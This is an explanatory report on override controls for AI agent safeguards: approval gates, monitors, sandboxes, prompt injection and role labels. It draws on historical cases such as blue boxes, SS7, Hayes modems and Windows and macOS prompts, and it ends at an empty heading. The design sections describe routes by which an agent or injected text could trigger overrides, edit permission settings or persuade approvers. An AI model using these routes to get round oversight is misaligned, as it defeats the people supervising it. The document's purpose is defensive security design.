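# Override controls that an AI agent can reach or trigger

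## What an override is and which text an agent can write

An AI agent is a language model that software has connected to tools, so it can edit files, run commands, open web pages or send messages. Models make mistakes, and strangers can write some of the text an agent reads, so the companies that build agents add safeguards to check or limit the actions a model proposes. An approval prompt makes the agent wait for a person to approve an action. A monitor is a program that inspects proposed actions and can refuse them. A sandbox, which the operating system enforces, limits the files and network addresses that the agent's commands can reach. Most of these safeguards have an override, which is a command, setting or button that allows an action the safeguard would otherwise stop.

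If an agent can type the override command or edit the override setting, the safeguard depends on the agent choosing not to. Anyone who can plant text in what the agent reads may then be able to trigger the override remotely.

### The loop and its labels

The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt, which reaches the model as one long sequence of tokens (numbers that stand for pieces of text). The model continues the sequence with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can set off hundreds of these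 rounds.

The model doesn't read or change files directly. It writes a request, and the harness runs it, refuses it or holds it until somebody decides, which is why most safeguards are placed there. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, and the history carries over when the user sends another message, until the conversation grows so long that Codex replaces it with a condensed version. A sentence from a web page that the agent opened an hour ago can therefore still be in the same sequence as the user's instructions.

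Role labels are meant to tell a model whether each part of its input came from the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool. According to Bolin, Codex's labels rank in priority from system at the top through developer and user to assistant, which marks the model's own earlier messages. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company gives every instruction an authority level and tells the model, when two instructions conflict, to follow the one with higher authority.

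A label records how text arrived, but not necessarily who wrote it. Codex reads instruction files from the project folder before starting work, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, and enters them under the user's label. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar file. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* explains that the harness delivers this file as a user message, and that the model adds a line to the file when a user asks the model to remember a rule. Text under the user's label may therefore come from a colleague, the author of a downloaded project, or the model in an earlier session.

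### Why the model cannot sort commands from content

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison named it in 2022. In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), Schneier, Brodt and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where an attacker types into the application, from indirect injection, where the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or shared document that the model later retrieves.

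The security technologist Bruce Schneier gave the standard explanation of why this works in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a May 2024 essay on Schneier on Security. Language models receive data and commands over the same channel, which engineers call in-band control. The old telephone network also used in-band control, obeying a 2600 Hz tone on the voice line, as do databases that run commands hidden in their entries. Defenders can block each trick they know about, but there are endless others. The telephone companies eventually switched to out-of-band control, sending commands over a separate channel that callers' voices could not enter. Schneier argues that this fix won't work for language models, because people want a model's input to change what it does.

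*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, Schneier on Security, 2025) extends the argument to agents. Nothing in a sequence of tokens shows which ones have more privilege. Attackers can copy the special markers that developers use to separate untrusted text, and they can claim a higher rank if developers rank instructions.

Role labels are the obvious reply to Schneier. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell tested how well they work. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages under different labels, so that the probes could learn only what a label does. Then they took 200 real conversations and relabeled the user's messages as tool output. If the models had relied on the labels, the probes' reading of "user" should have dropped to about zero, but it stayed between 76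 and 88 percent across four models. Inside these models, the labels barely separated user text from tool output, and the models identified a speaker largely by how the text sounded. All four were of modest size, 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

Schneier's argument is about models and does not extend to the harness, which is ordinary software and can store its permissions separately from the conversation text. Anthropic states that Claude Code enforces its permission rules itself, and that instructions in a prompt or project file affect what the model tries but not what the harness allows. Codex describes its sandbox in the prompt, but a web page that contradicts this description does not change the sandbox. The model's architecture therefore does not force a designer to leave an override in the conversation.

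### Gates, lists and the need for exceptions

Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce agent permissions to what the agent can touch and when it must ask. The sandbox determines what it can touch. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's sandbox denies network access to the agent's commands and lets them write only in the working folder and a few temporary folders. The approval gate determines when the agent must ask, and it holds an action until a person or a reviewing program permits it.

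A gate usually relies on a set of rules. A denylist permits every action that isn't on it, while an allowlist refuses every action that isn't on it. An action phrased in an unexpected way can therefore get past a denylist. Anthropic warns that a rule denying a command catches the form the model usually writes but can miss the same program started in another form. An allowlist refuses a command it doesn't recognize or triggers a request for approval.

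According to Anthropic's guidance for developers, Claude Code checks each request in a fixed order. It runs custom checking scripts first, then applies deny rules, rules that require a permission prompt, the session's permission mode, and allow rules. If the request is still undecided, it goes to a function supplied by the developer, which can ask a person to decide. One permission mode skips most prompts and so is an override in the full sense, though deny rules still apply in that mode. Overrides differ in how much they switch off, and a product may have several.

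Overrides are useful partly because safeguards raise false alarms. Claude Code prompts for any command it cannot fully parse and for every command longer than 10,000 characters, and many of those must be harmless. A safeguard may also fail to run. Some containers (isolated environments for running software) block the operating-system functions that Codex's sandbox needs, and in that case OpenAI advises relying on the container for isolation and turning the sandbox off inside it. Urgent work can also justify an override. An engineer whose company's website goes down overnight may reasonably prefer an unreviewed repair now to a reviewed one in the morning. Without a narrow exception, people in that position are likely to disable the whole safeguard, and constant prompting leads to approval fatigue, the habit of clicking yes. OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends adding a rule for the specific exception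 rather than granting broader access.

### A monitor that listens for a word

Suppose an online shop lets a coding agent deploy software, that is, put new versions into live use. A monitor blocks any deployment whose tests have failed. Its designers expected that an engineer would type "override" to bypass the block in an emergency, so the monitor allows the deployment if that word appears anywhere in the conversation.

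The table lists who else can supply the word and what each of them can still do after the designers replace the word with a key that only the engineer can press.

| Party | With the word | With the key |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Types it, perhaps only in a question about overrides | Presses the key |
| The agent | Writes it in any message, including a request for permission | Asks the user to press the key |
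| The author of a web page | Publishes it on a page the agent opens | Tries to mislead the agent or the user |
| Anyone who can edit a file the agent reads | Puts it in code, a comment or the project's instructions | Tries to mislead the agent or the user |
| A second agent | Sends a message containing it | Tries to get the first agent to ask |
| The monitor | Prints it in its own refusal notice | Nothing |

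An agent could open the gate without malice, just by reading the shop's own code, because several programming languages use "override" as a keyword. The case in the monitor's row is perhaps the most likely in practice. If the refusal notice includes a statement that this deployment needs an override, the next attempt succeeds because the harness has appended the notice to the conversation.

The designers might keep the word but accept it only in text labeled as the user's. That would exclude the web page and the refusal notice, but project files carry the same label, and the agent can write to some of them. The designers might instead ask a language model whether the user really meant it. That model would read the same conversation, and Ye and colleagues give reason to doubt that it could tell the user's text from a good imitation.

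Moving the override from the conversation to a key prevents five of the six parties from operating it, but only if the engineer is really the only one who can press the key. An agent that can generate keystrokes can still operate the override, and so can an agent that can edit the file where the monitor stores the key's state.

The test for any override is therefore to list every party that can change its state, directly or through a file, another program or another agent. Designers tend to miss the indirect routes. Codex may write in the project folder, but its harness keeps the subfolder with its own project settings read-only, which blocks the route through a file. The route through another program is harder to block. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools a user adds from elsewhere must enforce their own limits. An added tool with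 wide file access could therefore reach a setting that the agent's own commands cannot. One override can also expose another. Claude Code's prompt-skipping mode also skips the prompts for writes to its protected settings folder, and Anthropic tells users to use that mode only in isolated environments where the agent can do no damage.

### Four ways to reach an override

A party on the list may reach the override by saying the command, changing the setting, pressing the button, or persuading the person who holds it. Each route needs a different fix. Anthropic's *Cross-session messaging*, which covers messages between a user's separate Claude Code sessions, addresses the first three. If one session sends another a command, it arrives as plain text and the harness never executes it. A message also can't press the button, because it never counts as the user's consent and cannot answer a waiting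 permission prompt. Part of the protection for the setting is weaker. Claude Code instructs the receiving model never to change permission settings because another session asked, but this depends on the model obeying, whereas a read-only folder works regardless.

An agent can still persuade the person who holds the key, whatever channel the override uses, because someone has to tell that person what the key is for, and often the agent does. Showing the person the action itself helps. Claude Code's prompt for a shell command displays the command with a short description, and Anthropic says that the option to stop asking appears only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. If a reviewing model holds the key, persuading it is much the same as injecting a prompt into it.

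The shop's first monitor did not distinguish requesting an override from granting one, so an agent that wrote "may I have an override?" received it. An agent should be able to ask, because otherwise it will stall on every false alarm. In Codex, a request has no effect until the reviewer answers, and the action does not run if an automatic reviewer crashes or times out.

An agent can also ask another session to do something that its own session blocked. Claude Code tells its model never to do this. Otherwise an agent without permission could use the other session's permission, and that session would become a confused deputy, a program that uses authority given by one party on an object chosen by another without checking that the two belong together. The monitor with the key can also become a confused deputy. Suppose the engineer presses the key for a one-line repair, and the key allows whichever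 deployment comes next. If the agent has changed the code in the meantime, the engineer's approval applies to code the engineer never saw. Binding prevents this by tying an approval to one exact action. Claude Code's prompts let the user choose how far an approval extends: "yes" covers the command on the screen, while "yes, and don't ask again" can save a rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository.

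## Telephone networks that carried commands on the voice line

From the early 1950s into the 1980s, tones sent on the same circuits as conversations controlled much of the American long-distance telephone network. AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of that network, charged by the call and relied on its billing equipment to prevent free calls. It intended the tones for its own switches and operators, but a caller who could reproduce them could override the billing safeguard and place calls that went unrecorded.

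### A tone that marked an idle line

A trunk is a circuit between two switching offices. Before a call can use a trunk, the near office has to claim it and pass on the number, and afterwards each office has to detect that the other end has hung up. On short trunks, the offices sent these signals by switching a direct current on and off. *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling* (Weaver and Newell, 1954) explains that this method failed on many long-distance trunks, either because they were too long or because they used newer equipment that carried several conversations at different frequencies and had no path for a direct current.

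The replacement was a single tone, which the same two engineers had presented to the American Institute of Electrical Engineers in *Single-Frequency Signaling System for Supervision and Dialing over Long-Distance Telephone Trunks* (1951). While a trunk was idle, each end sent the other a steady tone, at 2600 Hz on the newer equipment. To start a call, the near end stopped its tone and sent the digits. The far end's tone stopped when the called person answered, and when either side hung up, its tone resumed. The tone marked idle trunks rather than busy ones because it was within the range of the human voice and could not sound during a conversation.

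The digits could travel as short bursts of the same tone. A faster method combined two of six tones, all within the voice range, to represent ten digits and up to six control signals (Ritchie and Menard, 1978, *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*).

Keeping the signalling tone in the voice range saved money. A telephone circuit passed roughly 300 to 3000 Hz and was liable to remove or distort anything else, according to Smith in *the dangers of in-band signalling*. In 1954, some Bell equipment already used a 3700 Hz tone, which callers could not have imitated by singing into the phone. But every intermediate office that rearranged the circuits had to detect that tone, convert it to direct current and apply it again, whereas a 2600 Hz tone went straight through with the speech. The Bell System preferred the 2600 Hz tone, which worked on any line without extra equipment along the way.

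The engineers knew that voices could set off the receiver. They chose the highest frequency the lines could reliably carry, because speech imitates a high tone less often than a low one. They also added a guard circuit that counted sound at other frequencies against the tone, so that only a fairly pure note lasting about a twentieth of a second operated the receiver. Weaver and Newell then listened in on thousands of calls to learn what still triggered the receiver by mistake. At 2600 Hz, more than 90 percent of the false signals from speech came from the long "e" in words like "feet". In one series of tests they logged 69 false signals, including 48 caused by speech, 10 by circuit faults, and 2 by an adult whistling.

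The designers treated whistles as another source of noise. Their design made it unlikely that a caller would produce the signal by accident, but it did not stop a caller from doing so deliberately, because the guard circuit let through a steady, pure whistle. The receiver responded to pitch and purity and could not otherwise distinguish where a sound came from. The language models that Ye and colleagues tested have a similar weakness with text.

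### Why the bill showed a free call

The fraud worked because two offices tracked the same call in different ways. A caller dialed a toll-free number, and the local office connected the call to a trunk and recorded it as free. The caller then played a 2600 Hz tone into the telephone. The far office treated this tone as the idle signal and dropped the connection. The local office kept the trunk open because it monitored the caller's line, where the telephone was still off the hook. When the tone stopped, the far office registered the start of a new call and waited for digits, which the caller sent as pairs of tones.

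The far office now connected the call to any number the caller chose, while the local office, which handled billing, still had a toll-free call on record. In the terms of the previous section, the far office was a confused deputy, because it used the local office's authority to connect a number that the caller had chosen.

### Who worked it out

The company had published most of what an intruder needed. History of Phone Phreaking's *Some Historical Documents* lists a 1949 engineering paper by Dahlbom, Horton and Moody as the earliest public description of the chords that the site's author knows of. Weaver and Newell described the 2600 Hz system in detail in 1954. In November 1960 the Bell journal published Breen and Dahlbom's *Signaling Systems for Control of Telephone Switching*, a long survey of the whole subject.

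Ralph Barclay, an 18-year-old engineering student, came across that survey in a university library. Within weeks he had built a device from a battery, a rotary dial and a one-transistor oscillator, according to Washington State Magazine, which draws on the telephone historian Phil Lapsley. Over the next few months he built a better one in a blue metal case, with push buttons from an adding machine. AT&T later said in a memo that this was the first blue box, although Lapsley places the first known intruder in the mid-1950s. Lapsley's document index, Exploding the Phone, lists an FBI file on Barclay's arrest from September 1961. The court gave him a suspended sentence for a misdemeanor.

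Popular accounts, including the Schneier essay cited in the previous section, often start instead with John Draper, who took the name Captain Crunch from a toy whistle in a cereal box. *John Thomas Draper* (jericho, 2017) corrects this using Lapsley's book. Draper learned about both the whistle and the blue box from friends, years after others had. Some people could whistle the tone without a device. One was Joe Engressia, who was blind and had perfect pitch, and other users phoned him to have their boxes tuned by ear. The practice became widely known when Rosenbaum (1971) described it in *Secrets of the Little Blue Box*, an article in Esquire. Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak read the article, built and sold boxes, and took in about $6,000.

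### Filters, new tones, detection and prosecution

AT&T could have tightened the guard circuit, which already filtered callers' sounds, but a stricter filter would also have blocked more of the sounds customers could send. In-band equipment already restricted which frequencies they could use, and some people's ordinary speech cut off their own calls. A phone phreak, as the hobbyists called themselves, argued in an interview with AT&T's magazine that the company had the equipment to stop 95 to 98 percent of blue boxes at the source but preferred to spend its money on security staff. His claim was a guess, and he had a personal interest in making it. Even with a filter that effective, the far office would still have acted on any tone that got through.

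Changing the tones did not help for long. Schneier on Security mentions that AT&T could sometimes alter them, make them more complicated or try to keep them secret. Barclay's first box worked only some of the time because AT&T was still replacing single-tone digits with chords, but his second box produced the chords. AT&T could hardly keep the tones secret, since anybody on the line could hear them and the company's engineers had described them in print. Nor could it change them often, because the offices at both ends of a trunk had to use the same tones and the existing equipment was a very large investment.

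Detection was more successful. *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article by Gum and Oxford in the AT&T magazine from about 1978, dates the first automatic test units to the early 1960s. Investigators also looked for implausible calls. A telephone company lawyer told the National Wiretap Commission in the 1970s that nobody talks to an airline's information desk for half an hour, so a toll-free call of that length deserved a closer look. By 1978 computers scanned much of the network and printed the caller's number almost at once. But parts of the network had no scanning equipment, and people who made short calls from pay phones were hard to catch, according to Kleinfield's New York Times report of that year, *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system*.

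Detection also came after the call had gone through, so it had an effect only if prosecution followed. Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991) reprints the commission's testimony, which shows how slow prosecution was. In Las Vegas in 1973, the local telephone company gave the FBI about 32 suspect numbers over six months. Five cases led to indictments, and federal prosecutors declined seven more. The FBI agent in charge believed that federal law did not forbid owning a blue box, so agents tried to reach the house within minutes of a technician reporting one in use. The agent doubted that this could work among the apartment blocks of a large city. AT&T's lawyer put the company's total at about a thousand cases in a decade.

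Police arrested 160 blue-box users in 1976, and courts convicted 144 of them. Each conviction stopped one person, but anyone else with a telephone could still send the network's control tones.

The cost of this to AT&T is uncertain. Toll fraud of all kinds came to about $27 million in 1977, most of it probably through false credit-card numbers and calls charged to strangers. Gum and Oxford put the provable loss to electronic devices at a million dollars a year, but add that the true figure may be many times greater. Kleinfield compares the $27 million with toll revenues of $18 billion. On those figures, stopping blue boxes alone would never have saved enough to pay for rebuilding the network.

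### Moving the commands to their own network

AT&T rebuilt the system mostly for reasons other than fraud. Ritchie and Menard list four limitations of the old signaling tones: they were slow, could express few signals, were open to interference, and needed costly equipment at each end of every voice channel. Ritchie and Menard mention fraud only in half a sentence, under interference.

The new system, common channel interoffice signaling, took the commands off the voice circuits, so a whistle on a voice circuit had no effect. The trunk carried only the conversation. A separate data link between the computers that controlled the two offices carried everything else, including the request for a trunk, the number, the answer and the hang-up. Dahlbom, who had co-written the 1949 paper and the 1960 survey on the old signals, set out the new format with Ryan in the same issue of the journal. Each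 link ran at 2400 bits per second and sent units of 28 bits. A typical unit had a short code for the signal, 13 bits naming one of 8,192 trunks, and eight check bits to catch transmission errors.

Moving commands off the voice line and onto a separate data link removed a built-in check. Under the old system, digits that arrived over a trunk also showed that the trunk worked. A data link can carry the commands for a call even when the voice circuit is dead, so the new system had to send a test tone around the voice path before each call. Any system that sends commands separately from the thing they control needs a way to check that the commands still match its actual state.

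The idea of carrying signals on separate circuits was much older than the fraud. In a trial that began in 1922, the Bell System moved the signals for 240 trunks between New York and Philadelphia onto telegraph circuits, and the arrangement stayed in service through the 1940s. It did not spread widely because the machinery was expensive to maintain and few routes had enough trunks to justify it. Engineers returned to the idea in the early 1960s, when computer-controlled switches were on the way. An international committee approved a common specification in 1968 and the final version in 1972. The first American link, between Madison and Chicago, opened in May 1976.

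Manufacturing, installation and capital limited the Bell System to converting about thirty of its older long-distance offices to the new signaling each year. A trunk could use the new signaling only when the offices at both ends had it, so converting half of the offices would convert only about a quarter of the trunks, if traffic were spread evenly. The planners wrote a program that ordered the conversions to maximize the number of trunks with both ends converted, without taking fraud into account. They expected to cover about 80 percent of the trunks between long-distance offices by 1985, nine years after the first link and more than twenty years after Barclay's arrest.

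Until then the old and new systems ran side by side. Dahlbom and Ryan state that the new signaling eliminates fraudulent manipulation only in a network that uses it throughout. International calls were further behind. All the undersea cables still used an in-band system with tones at 2400 and 2600 Hz, and the first international service with the new type of signaling was due in 1978.

Signaling System No. 7 (SS7) became the standard in the 1980s. Most of the world's public telephone networks have since stopped using in-band signaling, and the old tone tricks no longer work on modern equipment, according to digitalforensics.ch. Callers still dial with audible tones on push-button telephones, but they can only use them to request a call. The local office determines the route and the charge.

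### Anyone on the signaling network could still give orders

Separating commands from the voice line stopped callers from operating the controls, but every telephone company still could. The 1970s message format had check bits to catch errors caused by line noise, but it had no field that proved who the sender was, so a well-formed message from the wrong sender would go undetected. Leaving out such a field was perhaps reasonable while only a few large companies could send these messages. SS7 was still designed on the assumption that connected companies could be trusted, and the number of those companies then grew.

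Mobile phones made the gap serious. When a subscriber travels abroad, the foreign network notifies the home network that the phone is there, and the home network forwards calls and texts to it. The protocol gives the home network no way to verify the notification. Any company with access to the signaling network, or anyone who has rented or stolen that access, can claim to be hosting a phone that has never left home.

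In January 2017, thieves in Germany emptied bank accounts by intercepting the one-time codes that several banks texted to customers for approving transfers. The thieves already had the customers' banking logins, and they worked through a foreign operator's network to redirect the texts of some O2-Telefónica subscribers. O2-Telefónica confirmed the attack to Süddeutsche Zeitung that May and said it had blocked the foreign operator. The code was an approval gate in the sense used here, and only the customer was supposed to be able to answer it. But the code went to whichever network had most recently claimed the customer's phone, so anyone who could send that claim could in effect operate the gate.

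Blocking one operator, like prosecuting one blue-box user, leaves the underlying weakness in place. Operators have since put firewalls on their signaling links to reject implausible messages, such as a request about a domestic subscriber from a network with no reason to send one. In July 2025 researchers at Enea, a company that sells such firewalls, reported that a surveillance firm had been getting past some of them to locate people's phones. The firm encoded the subscriber's identity in an unusual but permissible form that the firewalls could not decode but the network behind them accepted. Like any denylist, the firewalls let through whatever their rules did not identify as bad.

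Regulators have instead tried to limit who can send SS7 commands. Operators had been leasing Global Titles, the addresses that SS7 uses to route messages, to other businesses, some of which used them to intercept texts and track phones. In April 2025, the British regulator Ofcom banned new leases immediately and required most existing ones to end by April 2026. The ban reduces the number of parties that can send commands from British addresses, but it doesn't stop operators elsewhere from abusing their own access, and SS7 messages still carry no proof of who sent them.

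### The modem that waited for silence

In 1981, the American company Hayes introduced the Smartmodem, a dial-up modem that let computers exchange data over telephone lines. It received both commands and the user's data over one connection from the computer. During a call, it passed everything along as data. To give it a command without hanging up, the computer first had to send an escape sequence of three identical characters in a row, with about a second of silence before and after.

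The modem treated those three characters as a command only if a second of silence came before and after them. A document might well contain the characters, but a computer sending a file at full speed doesn't pause around them, so the modem transmitted them like any others. This was in-band control with a guard that was better than the telephone company's. The guard depended on timing, which the words in a file cannot set, so nobody could plant a command just by getting the right text into a document.

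Requiring a pause before and after the escape sequence did not protect against anyone who could control the timing. Any program on the computer could pause, send the characters and pause again. Sometimes a remote caller could do this too, because many host computers echoed each typed character back to the caller. If the caller typed the sequence with the required pauses, the host would send it to its own modem with the same timing. Operators of such systems often turned the escape sequence off.

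Hayes patented the pause, and some competitors avoided the license fee by selling modems that accepted the three-character escape sequence without it. In the late 1990s pranksters found that they could disconnect people who owned these modems. They put the escape sequence and a hang-up command inside a routine network test message, which the receiving computer copies back to the sender. The victim's computer then sent the command through its own modem, which hung up. Modems that required the pause ignored the command, because other data in the packet came immediately before the escape sequence.

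The cable to an external modem usually offered a way to hang up without sending a command along with the data. One of its wires carried only a signal that the computer was ready, and users could set most modems to end the call when that signal dropped. No file or test message could change that signal, but any program that controlled the port could.

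## Operating system prompts that a program must not be able to answer

Like the modem, an operating system may be unable to distinguish a user's command from a program's. When a program tries to install software or read someone's photos, the system may pause it and show the user a prompt for approval. But the program can usually draw windows and generate clicks, so it may be able to answer the prompt itself. It may also display a fake prompt and collect whatever the user types.

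### The trusted path

In 1985 the US Defense Department issued the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, a standard for grading computer security. Its requirements included a trusted path, which lets a person at a terminal communicate directly with the parts of the system that enforce security. The standard's glossary defines a trusted path as one that only the person or the trusted system can activate and that untrusted software cannot imitate. The Federation of American Scientists hosts the text in its online archive *The Rainbow Books*.

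The lower grades, C1, C2 and B1, did not require a trusted path. A B2 system had to provide one for login, and only the user could start communication over it. A B3 system had to provide one whenever a user needed to be sure they were communicating directly with the trusted system, for example when changing the security level of a session. At B3 the trusted system could also start communication, and the path had to be isolated and "unmistakably distinguishable from other paths". A1, the highest grade, required stronger proof that the design was sound but no further features.

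If only the user can start a login, any login window that appears unasked is fake. Once the system can start one too, users have to recognize a genuine window by something no program can copy. The same is true of permission prompts, because a program's request triggers them and the user may not be expecting one.

B3 also required administrators to take a separate, recorded step before using their security powers. Windows adopted a similar rule for ordinary computers about two decades later.

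### Keys that only Windows receives

A program can fill the screen with a copy of the login window and record the password. Windows guards against this by having the user first press Ctrl+Alt+Delete, called the secure attention sequence. According to Microsoft's *Initializing Winlogon*, the login component registers the combination as it starts, before any other program can. When the user presses the keys, Windows switches to a separate desktop with its own set of windows, leaving any fake login window on the old one.

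Microsoft picked Control-Alt-Delete because no existing program used it. A Microsoft engineer explained in *Why is control alt delete the secure attention sequence* (2005) that users of the older DOS system expected those keys to restart the machine, so DOS programs didn't use them.

The keys protect only people who insist on pressing them before they enter a password. A fake window that skips this step can still fool someone who doesn't notice.

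### A separate desktop for the prompt

User Account Control, introduced in Windows Vista in 2007, extended this protection to permission prompts. Fathi, Microsoft's vice president for core operating system development, reported in the 2008 post *User Account Control* that 75 percent of machines outside managed settings had a single account with full administrator rights. Any program the owner started could therefore change the whole system. Vista ran an administrator's programs with ordinary rights and prompted for approval when one needed more.

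By default the prompt appears on a secure desktop that only Windows processes can access, according to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*. The program that made the request remains on the ordinary desktop, so it cannot click the button. Switching desktops also defeats a trick described in Microsoft's *User Account Control* policy pages, in which software displays a false mouse cursor so that a user presses Allow while aiming at something else.

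The secure desktop doesn't stop a program from drawing a fake prompt on the ordinary desktop. A fake "yes" button doesn't help the program, because Windows never receives the click. A fake password box is more dangerous, because the program can keep the password. Administrators normally only click, but other users have to enter an administrator's credentials, so a convincing fake is a greater threat when those users are at the computer. Windows therefore fully meets only half of the 1985 definition.

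The Defense Department's May 2026 security guide for Windows 11 still requires the separate desktop, in a rule that STIG Viewer lists as *User Account Control must prompt administrators for consent on the secure desktop* (2026).

Approval creates a further problem, because the approved program then runs on the ordinary desktop beside less trusted ones. Google Project Zero (2026), a team that looks for unknown security flaws, describes how Windows came to separate them. Before Vista, any program on a user's desktop could control the windows of any other, even one with more power. Vista gave each program an integrity level, which Microsoft's *UAC Processes and Interactions* describes as a measurement of trust. A web browser might have a low level and a disk partitioning tool a high one. Windows blocks most input from a lower level to a higher one, so an unapproved program can't simply type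 commands into an approved one.

### A prompt that a program could switch off

Vista's prompts annoyed people, and for Windows 7 Microsoft offered four levels, from a prompt at every system change to no prompts. Microsoft's January 2009 post *User Account Control (UAC)* explains that, under the new default, Windows would prompt users when a program tried to change the system but not when they changed Windows settings themselves.

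The prompt level was a Windows setting. In the test version, a program could operate the settings panel as though it were the user and turn off all later prompts without triggering one. The secure desktop did not prevent this because there was no prompt to show on it.

Microsoft at first called this behavior "by design". It reversed that position about three hours after restating it, according to istartedsomething (2009), a blog that followed the dispute. Microsoft's *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* announced two fixes. The settings panel would run at a high integrity level, so opening it would require approval and less trusted programs could not send it keystrokes. Any change to the prompt level would also need confirmation. Microsoft compared changing the setting to changing a password, which requires the user to enter the current password first.

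Microsoft still argued that the danger was smaller than it looked. It said that once an attacker has code running on the machine, nothing that happens afterwards matters. This is partly right, since such code can damage the user's own files without administrator rights. But one reader whom Microsoft quoted wanted a warning anyway, because somebody would eventually get past the other defenses. Microsoft's argument is even weaker for an AI agent, since the owner installs the agent on purpose and relies on the prompts to limit what it does next.

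Microsoft has since moved towards that reader's position. Its newer feature, Administrator protection, requires users to prove their identity before each administrator task, for instance with a PIN, so a generated click is no longer enough. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* also describes a hidden account that holds the extra rights, separate from the user's own files and settings, and commits the company to fixing reported ways around the barrier. Microsoft had not given flaws in the older prompts that priority.

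### How macOS came to refuse generated clicks

Apple began by fixing individual prompts. In October 2017, it disclosed that a malicious program could use a synthetic click (one generated by software) to get past the prompt guarding the keychain, where macOS stores passwords. Apple fixed this by requiring the user's password, which a program can't enter unless it already has it.

That fixed one prompt, but in August 2018 the security researcher Patrick Wardle, whom Apple credited with the keychain report, showed that generated clicks could still get through in some circumstances, according to AppleInsider's *'Synthetic Click' attack re-emerges in macOS High Sierra at Defcon*.

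By then Apple had announced a broader fix. *Your Apps and the Future of macOS Security* (Martel, Yancey and Jacobson, 2018) told developers that macOS relies on users to make security decisions and therefore has to distinguish a user's action from software driving the screen. Earlier protections covered only some of the system's dialogs, and users were now making these decisions in too many places for that approach to work. From macOS Mojave, released later that year, the system would accept software-generated clicks and keystrokes only from programs that the user had approved for that purpose in the system settings.

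Apple's allowlist exempted some older programs that would otherwise have stopped working. In June 2019 Wardle found that macOS did not properly check whether a program using the exemption was the genuine one, according to TechRadar's *Security flaw in macOS Mojave embarrasses Apple ahead of WWDC 2019* (2019). An exemption for a named program depends on reliably checking that program's identity. This was the third time Wardle had found a way through the click protections, according to a WIRED report that MacSurfer carried.

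Mojave also restricted a way of getting protected data that needed no clicks. Apple's mail program has to read the user's messages, so a program without access to them might have obtained them by sending commands to the mail program, making the mail program a confused deputy. Martel and colleagues announced that macOS would ask the user before letting one program control another in this way, except for commands that revealed little, such as opening a document.

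Programs supply part of the text in some of these prompts. Apple requires developers building for Mojave to explain why their program wants the camera or the user's photos, and macOS shows the explanation when it asks for permission. This helps honest developers, but a dishonest one could use the explanation to mislead the user.

### What strict prompts cost

In Vista's first months, half of all sessions (measured from login to logout or for 24 hours) included at least one prompt. By August 2008 that share had fallen to a third. The number of different programs and tasks causing prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149, largely because software makers stopped requiring administrator rights that their programs didn't need. This benefit didn't depend on anyone reading the prompts.

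The evidence that people read these prompts is poor. Fathi reported that consumers using administrator accounts approved 89 percent of prompts in the original Vista and 91 percent after its first major update. These figures alone prove little, because people start most installations themselves and ought to approve them. More worryingly, only 13 percent of participants in a lab study could give specific details about why they were seeing a Vista prompt. When Microsoft tested new designs that showed the file's origin and highlighted verified publishers, 83 percent could explain the prompt. Fathi gave no sample size for either result, but the large gap suggests that showing people what they are approving matters as much as stopping programs from answering the prompt.

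Some experienced users turned Vista's prompts off altogether. Windows 7 kept that option and added another that showed the prompts on the ordinary desktop instead of the secure one, partly because some video drivers made switching to the secure desktop slow. Microsoft noted that this removed a barrier against software faking the user's response. Windows 2000 required Ctrl+Alt+Delete at login by default on servers but not on workstations, although Microsoft warned that going without it could compromise security.

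Administrator protection is likely to meet the same resistance. Microsoft planned to release it in late August 2026 and leave it off until an administrator enables it, according to a notice in itelio's *Exclude Windows 365 Cloud PCs from Administrator Protection Policy*. Microsoft advises against enabling it on machines that need Hyper-V or the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which run other operating systems inside Windows. Many software developers use these tools, and their machines are among the most likely to run coding agents. If administrator protection blocks a program's update, Microsoft suggests temporarily disabling the feature, which removes the protection from every other program as well.

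In a 2018 complaint that MacSurfer reproduced, a developer accepted Apple's aim but objected that the Mac's new approval rules caused trouble for legitimate programs that control other software, including those for automation, accessibility and remote control. Mac OS X Automation was less critical, saying the rules added work when setting up a tool but little afterwards.

Accessibility is the hardest case, because some people cannot use a computer unless a program reads the screen and clicks for them. The option to sign in to Windows without Ctrl+Alt+Delete exists for people with certain physical impairments, according to Microsoft's *Interactive logon*. Vista's limits on input would have stopped screen readers from reading or operating programs running as administrator, so Microsoft exempted accessibility tools. Microsoft's *Why is it so hard to write a program that requires UI* (2012) explains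 that the exemption is hard to obtain because it bypasses the protection. To qualify, a tool must be digitally signed and stored in a protected system folder.

Windows starts an exempt accessibility tool without asking for consent, because people who need the tool to click the prompt might otherwise be unable to start it. The lack of a prompt makes the exemption attractive to attackers. Google Project Zero found nine ways around Administrator protection and traced five of them to this exemption. Microsoft fixed all nine and now runs exempt tools under a restricted form of the hidden administrator account, where the user's other programs have less influence over them.

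macOS leaves the decision to the user, who approves each such tool in the system settings. Apple's engineers described an approved tool as effectively impersonating the user, and an AI agent that operates a browser through generated clicks may need the same permission.

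## OpenClaw: approval by chat command and settings the agent could change

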